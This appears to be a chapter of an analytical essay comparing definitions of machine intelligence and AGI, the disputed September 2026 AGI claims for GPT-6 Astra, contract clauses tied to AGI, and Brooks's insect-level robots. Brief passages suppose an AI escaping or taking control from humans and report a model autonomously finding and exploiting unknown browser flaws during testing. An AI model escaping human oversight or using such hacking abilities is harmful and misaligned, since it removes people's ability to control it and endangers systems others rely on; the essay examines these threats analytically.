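Leike and Hutter (2015) show how severe the problem can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A universal prior is a set of weights like those in the formula. They give a huge weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one chosen policy, but the first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero for ever. With those weights, the chosen policy scores almost as high as any agent can, even if the policy is to do nothing. In a simpler case, the first action leads either to full reward for ever or to none. If that environment has a weight of 0.999,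 every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending entirely on its first action.

The choice of reference machine also affects the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure is based on one reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that it can score close to zero when the measure is based on another. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

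Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that a new reference machine could change how agents compare. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and found that natural choices didn't much affect the order of the basic agents they examined. This is compatible with Leike and Hutter's proofs, which use machines that they themselves call unnatural. But there is no agreed account of which machines are natural. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) goes a small way toward one by arguing that a suitable class of machines, if one exists, can't be so broad that it allows arbitrary weights. Until someone finds such a class, a claim that one agent has more universal intelligence than another should specify the reference machine, just as a claim that an AI is "human-level" should specify which humans.

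### Whether effort should count

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the formula also ignores the agent's own computation, although it weights environments by their complexity. Legg and Hutter left computation out deliberately. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

Wang objects that people don't usually think it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best, which is more or less what AIXI does. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has limited memory and speed, may face new tasks at any moment, and has to do its best in the time available. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which we call instinct in an animal and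 computation in a machine. Chen reports a survey of experts in which 56% agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, a higher share than for any of the other eight definitions in the survey.

The choice affects whether "superintelligence" makes sense. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, Wang sees no obstacle to machines that greatly exceed us. If it is a set of principles for coping with limited resources, a machine might apply them more powerfully than we can, but Wang thinks it would still be doing something we understood. Neither choice makes a machine any safer. Legg and Hutter's view of effort seems better for judging danger, since a network attack does the same damage however much computing it took. The amount of computing still matters because it affects how many such machines someone could afford to run.

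### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and priors into skill at tasks it has not met before. Priors are what the system starts with, such as an infant's innate sense that the world contains objects. Experience is the practice it then gets.

If two students score 90% in an exam, one after a week of study and the other after three years of practising similar questions, they have shown equal skill, but most of us would say that the first learns more quickly. Chollet thinks that AI researchers had made the mistake of measuring only skill. If they allow a system unlimited practice and built-in knowledge, they can produce almost any level of skill, and the result reveals little about the system's intelligence.

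The definition therefore also needs generalization difficulty, which is how far the new tasks differ from anything the system has practised, and scope, which is the range of tasks in question. Chollet also built ARC, a benchmark of puzzles that each require the solver to work out a new rule from a few examples. The puzzles assume only the basic knowledge that humans are born with.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. This supports Chollet's claim that a score alone leaves out something important. But the survey measured efficiency by comparing performance with cost, not with the amount of experience a system needed.

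This definition is hard to make exact. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical commentary, expresses doubt that anyone knows how to measure generalization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, and that Chollet's may be so narrow that it measures only skill at one kind of puzzle.

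Chen's main objection to Chollet's definition is that it departs from ordinary usage. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grew up. This is less strange in light of a distinction psychologists have used since the 1940s between fluid ability, which we use on new problems, and crystallized ability, which depends on what we know (Pothos and Widdows, 2025, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*). Chollet's definition is close to fluid ability, which declines with age while crystallized ability grows.

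Chen also criticises the definition for assuming unlimited data and computing power. This seems to misread Chollet, who was objecting to tests that allow unlimited experience.

A more serious drawback for threat claims is that a machine can do harm with a skill it learned very inefficiently. Learning efficiency matters when the predicted harm depends on the machine encountering something new, such as a defence that nobody has used before.

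### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into two parts. Prediction is working out what will happen, and steering is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. A chess player, for example, has to predict the opponent's replies and choose moves that lead towards a win.

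Chen reaches a similar definition in a different way. The best of the six definitions Chen compares is that intelligence is the ability to predict. Researchers can easily check a prediction, and a system that predicts accurately in a test will probably do so in similar conditions outside it. But prediction alone is not enough. If two people both foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they have predicted equally well, but one has acted more sensibly. The definition would also make a weather forecasting system intelligent, which few people would accept. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

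The weak point is "benefit": an animal benefits when it survives or reproduces, but it is harder to say what benefits a machine. "Steering" avoids this problem because a system can steer toward an outcome that does not benefit it. We still need to know which outcome the system is aiming for before we can tell whether it steers well, and this may be difficult to find out if the system picked up its goals during training.

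Steering towards an outcome is very close to achieving a goal, so this is arguably a version of the goal-based definition. Its advantage is that it encourages us to look for evidence of each ability separately, and Ruth's machine would need both.

### An insect, a chess engine and a language model

The table applies the definitions to three cases. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

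| Definition | Insect | Chess engine | Current language model | Degrees below the human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to humans | No | No | Yes in conversation, no in structure | Not in a pass-or-fail test |
| Achieving goals (Legg and Hutter) | Yes, to a low degree | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptation with limited resources (Wang) | As far as it learns | No | Disputable | Yes |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | As far as it learns | No, once finished | To some degree | Yes, between similar systems |
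| Prediction and steering | Yes, to a low degree | Yes, within chess | Yes, especially as an agent | Yes |

The insect is a difficult case because much of its skill is inherited. Pothos and Widdows wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home, just as we don't call a person intelligent for learning to walk. They say much the same of the nests that ants and bees build, and attribute the ingenuity to the evolution of the species. Wang and Chollet would presumably agree, and would look for what the insect learns in its own lifetime. Ants do learn some things, since Legg and Hutter mention research on how they remember patterns when they retrace a path to food without a scent trail. The goal-based definition is broader, because success counts whether the ability is learned or inherited.

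The definitions disagree most about the chess engine. It predicts and steers superbly within chess, but Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, picks the best one nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. Someone who finds that ranking absurd probably thinks of intelligence as solving hard problems rather than doing well in a wide range of environments. Chollet's definition measures the acquisition of new skills, so a finished engine gets no credit, though a program that teaches itself chess would get some while it was learning.

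Current language models can converse as a person would, but nothing in them closely matches a brain. Pothos and Widdows think chatbots lack a body and, apparently, awareness. The leading models clearly count as intelligent under the goal-based definition, since they now complete many kinds of task, even if nobody can calculate their Υ. Chollet's definition is harder to apply. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which looks efficient, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Wang's definition is hard to apply for a similar reason, since a model adapts within a session while its underlying parameters usually stay fixed.

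All the definitions except the pass-or-fail kind of resemblance allow for degrees of intelligence below the human level, but they don't all put insects and people on one scale. Chollet holds that we can compare two systems only if they have similar priors, and only within the scope they share, and a bee and a person share little scope and few priors. Legg and Hutter offer a single scale, from 0 to 1, but it doesn't mark the human level. They suspect that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the common assumption that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, along one line with humans as the benchmark, but none of these definitions provides such a ranking by itself.

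The informal goal-based definition is the best starting point for judging threat claims. We can use it to describe both a beetle-like robot and a machine that out-plans governments, and it focuses on what a machine can bring about. It also leaves open whether the machine's goals are sensible, a question philosophers disagree about. Its weakness is that the phrase "a wide range of environments" is too vague to test, so anyone who uses the definition in a threat claim should name the environments and goals they mean.

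## Deciding what counts as human-level

People who claim that AI is dangerous seldom list the environments and goals they have in mind. They usually say "human-level" instead, and leave the listener to work out which humans, which tasks and which test. The answers vary so much that in September 2026 well-informed people disagreed about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows that whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those that require efficient learning or a full profile of human abilities. It could not be judged under economic definitions because there was too little evidence about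 how much human labour the systems were replacing.

### Which humans

Companies that define human-level AI tend not to specify which humans they mean. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare three corporate definitions. Google defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as the point where an AI can match human performance at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan note that "humans" could mean the best person at a given task, a person chosen at random, the average person, or all of humanity.

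These readings set very different standards. To match a randomly chosen adult at chess, a program needs to know little more than the rules, but to match the best player it has to play as well as Magnus Carlsen. No human has ever met the "best person" standard on every task at once, since nobody is both the best chess player and the best heart surgeon. A machine that was "human-level" in this sense would be close to a superintelligence.

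People also set a high standard for which humans AI must match but a low one for how many kinds of work it must do. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has compared its model Claude's coding with that of the company's top engineers, and has suggested that some models may already be a kind of AGI.

Shane Legg, who wrote the universal intelligence paper with Hutter and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for an artificial agent that can at least do the kinds of cognitive thing that people can typically do. The standard is deliberately modest, and an agent could meet it without being able to write a great symphony. In November 2026 Legg provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg had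 suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to a group of researchers in the early 2000s, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. None of them knew that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no version of the human standard can define AGI. People differ in ability, culture, education and the tools they can use. There is also no agreement on which tasks to use when comparing a machine with them, how to combine the results, or what limits to set on time or resources. The claim that a machine performs "at the level of a human" therefore has no fixed meaning. Majumdar adds that humans are not general, because they do well at what their surroundings have prepared them for, such as conversation, and fail at long sums that any calculator can do.

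Majumdar instead proposes that every claim about AGI specify a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, a measure of success and a resource budget. Without these, the claim is undefined rather than false. Even with them, a small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. Suppose AGI requires success on 90% of tasks, and a machine succeeds on 90.5% of a particular mix. If we shift one percentage point of the mix from tasks it passes to tasks it fails, the same machine scores 89.5% and no longer counts as AGI.

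Defenders of the human standard reply that we have no other example to work from. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". Without that example, it would be hard to say which abilities a general intelligence needs or how they fit together. Hendrycks and colleagues use one well-educated adult as their standard, and expressly reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that all well-educated people know and can do.

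This seems a good enough answer to the complaint that people vary. Adults have different heart rates, but a doctor can still tell whether a patient's is normal by comparing it with the range for a particular population. It isn't clear exactly who counts as "well-educated", but a tester could replace the term with, say, the middle half of university graduates.

The complaint that humans aren't general is harder to answer. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) press it furthest in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that evolution made humans good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general only because we can't see our blind spots. Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because other people are so bad at it, and a program that plays far better isn't especially hard to write. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change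 the Definition of Intelligence* similarly argues that AI abilities look uneven to us partly because we measure them against our own, which would also look uneven by another standard.

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis and Musk say a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains never have enough, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

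Both sides could be right, because one is describing an idealised brain and the other a real one. For threat claims, the important comparison is with humans, whether or not their intelligence is general, because humans would have to stop a machine that tried to take control. But the machine would probably face governments, armies and companies, which can do far more than one well-educated adult. A machine could meet the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues and still be less capable than an intelligence agency, though a million copies of it might match one.

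The human level also has no special place on the scale. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, calls it "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He and other early researchers expected machines to surpass it. Musser adds that many people now use "AGI" for superhuman machines, which confuses how capable a machine is with how wide a range of tasks it can do.

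### Which tasks

Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "its actuators or sensors". By their standard, Karim's beetle-like robot would get no credit for crossing a room or getting up after a fall. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise a similar definition by Hassabis for excluding physical tasks such as walking, which are easy for people and have long been hard for machines.

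OpenAI's charter uses a definition based on work instead. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the system must be capable across many kinds of work and able to do it without a person directing every step. An economic definition seems easier to check than a cognitive one, because people already put prices on work. But the charter doesn't settle whether physical work counts. If it does, a machine with no hands might fail however good it was at mathematics, because plumbing and nursing are economically valuable. Prices also change, and if machines can do a job cheaply, its pay will probably fall. The job will then make up a smaller share of the work that the definition measures.

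Fletcher and Khan describe a more concrete proposal from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and an employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, so a surgeon's job counts for more than a cleaner's. This weighting is useful to an economist, but it would be misleading in a claim that AI is dangerous, because the jobs that pay most aren't necessarily the ones that would help a machine escape human control.

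Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between the two kinds of task. They say their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict how much work machines will take over.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would rather abandon lists of tasks. They want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that their proposal is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but unlike Chollet, they don't want to measure progress against humans. They also expect specialised systems to beat general ones, because a system that only has to fold proteins can put all its resources into that.

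They argue that a goal should be achievable, consistent with its name and measurable, and their main complaint about rival definitions is that each fails at least one of these requirements. They say that Legg and Hutter's definition demands strong performance in too many environments to be achievable. In their view, the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues isn't really about generality because it copies humans. OpenAI's would require testers to check an ever-growing set of jobs.

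But the proposal still has the problems it identifies. "Exceed humans at any task humans can do" brings back the human standard without making clear which humans. The list of tasks is also just as long, though a tester could measure learning speed on a sample. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined which tasks are useful. Their idea is probably more useful as advice to engineers than as a standard of comparison.

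The choice of tasks can also change a forecast by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, and that forecast didn't reach a 50% chance until 2116.

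The two answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, so the respondents weren't supposed to add decades for employers to adopt the machines. Perhaps "every task" made them think of separate puzzles, while "every occupation" made them think of a particular surgeon or teacher dealing with a whole working day. A reader who sees "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" needs to know which question the experts were answering. The dates are also less useful now, because the respondents gave them before the rapid progress of 2024 to 2026.

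### Which test

The best-known attempt to turn "human-level" into a number is the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. To count as AGI, a machine must at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard model of human cognition in psychology. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

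The score covers ten broad abilities, which contribute up to 10 points each. A machine with 100 points is AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
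| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
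| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attribute the zero to models being "frozen" after training, so that they began each session having learned nothing from the last. A model could use a lot of text within a session, but they call relying on this a contortion that wouldn't work over weeks or months. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps. On one set of spatial puzzles, for example, an OpenAI model scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, against a human average of 88.9%.

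Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth. The total is a simple average, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A person who could form no new memories would lose only 10 points on this scale, but would find it very hard to hold a job or finish a long project. Khoja, who also worked on the score, and Hiscott say that a complete system is arguably only as strong as its weakest part.

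*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the average to take account of this. It uses the generalised mean:

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each x is the score for one ability, as a fraction of full marks, and p controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. If p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. If p is 0.5, low scores pull the result down more, and GPT-5 gets about 49%. As p approaches 0, so does GPT-5's result, because one of its ten scores is zero. The proposed measure averages the results over a range of p, which gives GPT-5 about 24%. So the same ten scores can put a model more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way, depending on how we combine them.

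Another worry is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe how people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single common factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human scores. Because of this pattern, a short test can be a fair guide to abilities it doesn't cover.

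Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Among models from 2023 and early 2024, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation in their scores, perhaps because newer models were better at everything. After models trained to reason step by step appeared in late 2024, the figure fell to 64%. That last group had only four models, so the drop is only suggestive. If the drop is real, a high score on one test has become a poorer guide to how a model will do on another.

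Human tests can also fail to predict what models do. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) discusses research that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and by their behaviour in matching practical tasks. The two rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The questionnaires measured attitudes rather than ability, but the result is a reason to check any human test before relying on it for a machine.

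Nobody seems to have published an official AGI score for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the previous year's figures. Anyone who quotes GPT-5's 57% as the state of AI today is therefore describing a model that is more than a year old. New scores are scarce partly because the tasks Hendrycks and colleagues specify aren't an automatic benchmark, so someone has to assess each ability by hand with the best tests available. In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

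### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch its president, Greg Brockman, said that in a few years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*).

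The AGI Society, a research organisation, observes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI had become more of a mission or spiritual concept, 虎嗅网 reports. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

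The most impressive evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark. An agent is put into a simple, unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve essentially all of the games. Astra scored 62.7% under one set-up and 99.9% under another, while the best models six months earlier scored about 1%.

The two set-ups differ in what the model retains between requests. In the standard one, Astra kept only the notes it wrote, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* The other used an adapter that also preserved the model's internal reasoning. The standard run used the higher of the two reasoning settings, so a lack of thinking time can't easily explain its lower score.

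The 99.9% figure is arguably the fairer one for comparing Astra with a human, because people who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. But the adapter works only with OpenAI's models, so comparing Astra with another company's model requires the standard set-up, for which the figure is 62.7%.

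GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was the first model to score 100% on the benchmark run by the ARC Prize foundation, but it did so with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up, it scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better than Astra with the standard set-up, scoring 79%.

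ARC Prize itself said that a perfect score on the benchmark wouldn't prove that a model was AGI. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

The AGI Society checked Astra against a long list of other tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's game. These include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and doing the jobs that people are paid to do. It found that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, that nobody had tried Astra on many of the proposed ones, and that for some the only evidence came from earlier models. It concluded that the published evidence didn't yet show that Astra was AGI. Brockman and Huang could still be right, since Astra might pass the tests that nobody had tried it on.

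The Society also warned against giving one system credit for another's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The result is better evidence of what OpenAI as a whole could do than of what Astra could do, though people were inclined to add it to the case for Astra.

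Forrester, a consultancy, published its own criteria for AGI in 2025 and later concluded that Astra met them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that can pursue goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. Astra wrote its own tools while playing the ARC games, and it learned as it went, though it forgot what it had learned when the run ended. Forrester thought Astra's collaboration was weak but sufficient. Writing the criteria down in advance was good practice, but the first of Forrester's four stages only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", and it is odd to call that general.

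Marcus preferred a list of ten difficult tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had compiled. They would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objected that several of the ten sound more like superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google set a much lower bar. He told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language, because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. By that standard, AGI arrived several years before Brockman announced it.

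Astra had strong benchmark results but didn't clearly meet the standard in OpenAI's own charter, which is outperforming humans at most valuable work. It scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that requires a model to automate a whole workflow. Reliability is part of the problem. According to 虎嗅网, Astra could work alone for 12 hours if a success rate of 50% was acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the rate had to be 80%. Few employers would accept a 50% success rate. A claim that AI is dangerous might require much less reliability, because an attacker who can try many times may only have to succeed once.

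Astra's danger didn't depend on whether it counted as AGI. Business Standard reports that Astra was the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. During testing, it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's browser. OpenAI didn't have to decide whether Astra was AGI before restricting access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

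### What depends on the choice

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's commercial rights would cover only OpenAI technology developed before AGI. Willison (2026) traces the later history of this agreement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. By 2023 the companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

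A profit threshold is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it doesn't test for it. A narrow product could earn $100 billion, and a highly intelligent system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. Fletcher and Khan ask what it would mean for an AI to "generate" a profit. They also point out that a threshold in a contract can reward companies for delaying a declaration that they have reached it, or for being vague about what their systems can do.

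In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Until the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that confirmation or until 2030, whichever came first. It would also keep its exclusive right to sell access to the models through its cloud service until AGI. Scientific American asked how the experts were supposed to decide, which the companies' announcement did not explain.

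The panel never had to decide what counted as AGI. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone. Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed at the Astra launch that the term "AGI" no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement. A formal declaration of AGI from OpenAI could have put billions of dollars in dispute a year earlier, but by September 2026 Brockman could talk about the AGI era without contractual consequences.

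On 30 November 2026, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to measure how far a system exceeds human ability.

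Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. We then look at the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th piece, and N is the number of pieces. If the model gave each correct piece a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random choice between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

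Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number that developers already calculate, and a model can keep improving on it long after getting full marks on an ordinary benchmark. But it doesn't show where human-level ability lies. People are bad at guessing the exact next word of a stranger's text, and language models probably overtook them at it years ago, when the models were still poor at planning and arithmetic. To say from a perplexity figure how far a model exceeds human ability, the companies would still have to choose which humans, tasks and tests to use for the comparison.

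Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

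The point about reinforcement learning seems the most serious. That kind of training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more dangerous while staying within the rules. To prevent this, a limit would need to cover particular abilities, such as hacking, and set a human standard for each, for example the level of a competent student or of the best team in an intelligence service.

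## Deciding what counts as insect-level

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks led a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that was trying to build AI with insect-level intelligence. Hardly anyone today would set a limit on AI at that level. In *Intelligence without Representation*, written in 1987 and published in 1991, Brooks gave the group's goal as "simple insect level intelligence within two years" and added that the goal was worth nothing if the group didn't achieve it. He thought most AI researchers had gone wrong by starting with humans.

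### Why Brooks started with insects

Brooks argued mainly from the history of life. By his figures, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects some 3 billion years later, and humans about 500 million years after that. Humans have had writing for less than 5,000 years. If abilities that took longer to evolve are harder, then the hard part of intelligence is moving around and reacting to a changing world. Brooks concluded that language and reasoning must be "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

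The time evolution took to produce an ability may not show how hard that ability is to build. Evolution doesn't aim at reasoning as an engineer might, so reasoning may have appeared late just because it would have done little for earlier animals. Some of the 3 billion years also went on things a robot builder doesn't need, such as cells with a nucleus. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) admitted that evolution had patched animals together from whatever already worked, and that copying them too closely might be a distraction.

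Brooks also told a parable about artificial flight. Some engineers from the 1890s travel to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. Back home, they try to reproduce what they saw and make great progress on reclining seats and double-paned windows. Brooks thought AI researchers were making the same mistake when they copied the most noticeable parts of human intelligence, such as chess and logic. The parable is a good warning against copying what is visible, but Brooks needed the evolutionary argument to show that insect behaviour is the essential part of intelligence.

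Brooks had better evidence in the robots of the time. Shakey, built in California in the late 1960s, and its successors used their sensors to build a model of the world, planned inside that model and then carried out the plan. Brooks reports that they were excruciatingly slow, even in rooms specially prepared for them. One of them, the Stanford Cart, failed when the sun moved, because the shifting shadows disrupted its estimate of its position.

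Brooks blamed the model, because programmers had already done the difficult part when they decided which facts to put in it. They would describe a chair to a machine as something a person can sit or stand on, and the machine would then work out that a hungry person could stand on the chair to reach some bananas. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's verdict that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building most of an intelligent system. In the same paper, Brooks recalls being struck that an insect can fly and navigate with only a hundred thousand neurons, which seemed far too few for complicated symbolic mathematics.

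Even Brooks took his idea of intelligence from people. He described it informally as "the sort of stuff that humans do, pretty much all the time". But most of that is walking through doorways and avoiding each other in corridors, and insects do something similar.

### How Allen worked

The group named its first robot Allen and a later one Herbert, after Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose approach to AI Brooks rejected. Allen had a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Allen's three layers of control.

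The bottom layer avoided objects. It treated every echo as a push away from its source, and the push weakened with the square of the distance, so a chair one metre away produced four times as strong a push as a chair two metres away. Allen added up the pushes and, if the total was strong enough, moved in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near, then scurry away without hitting anything.

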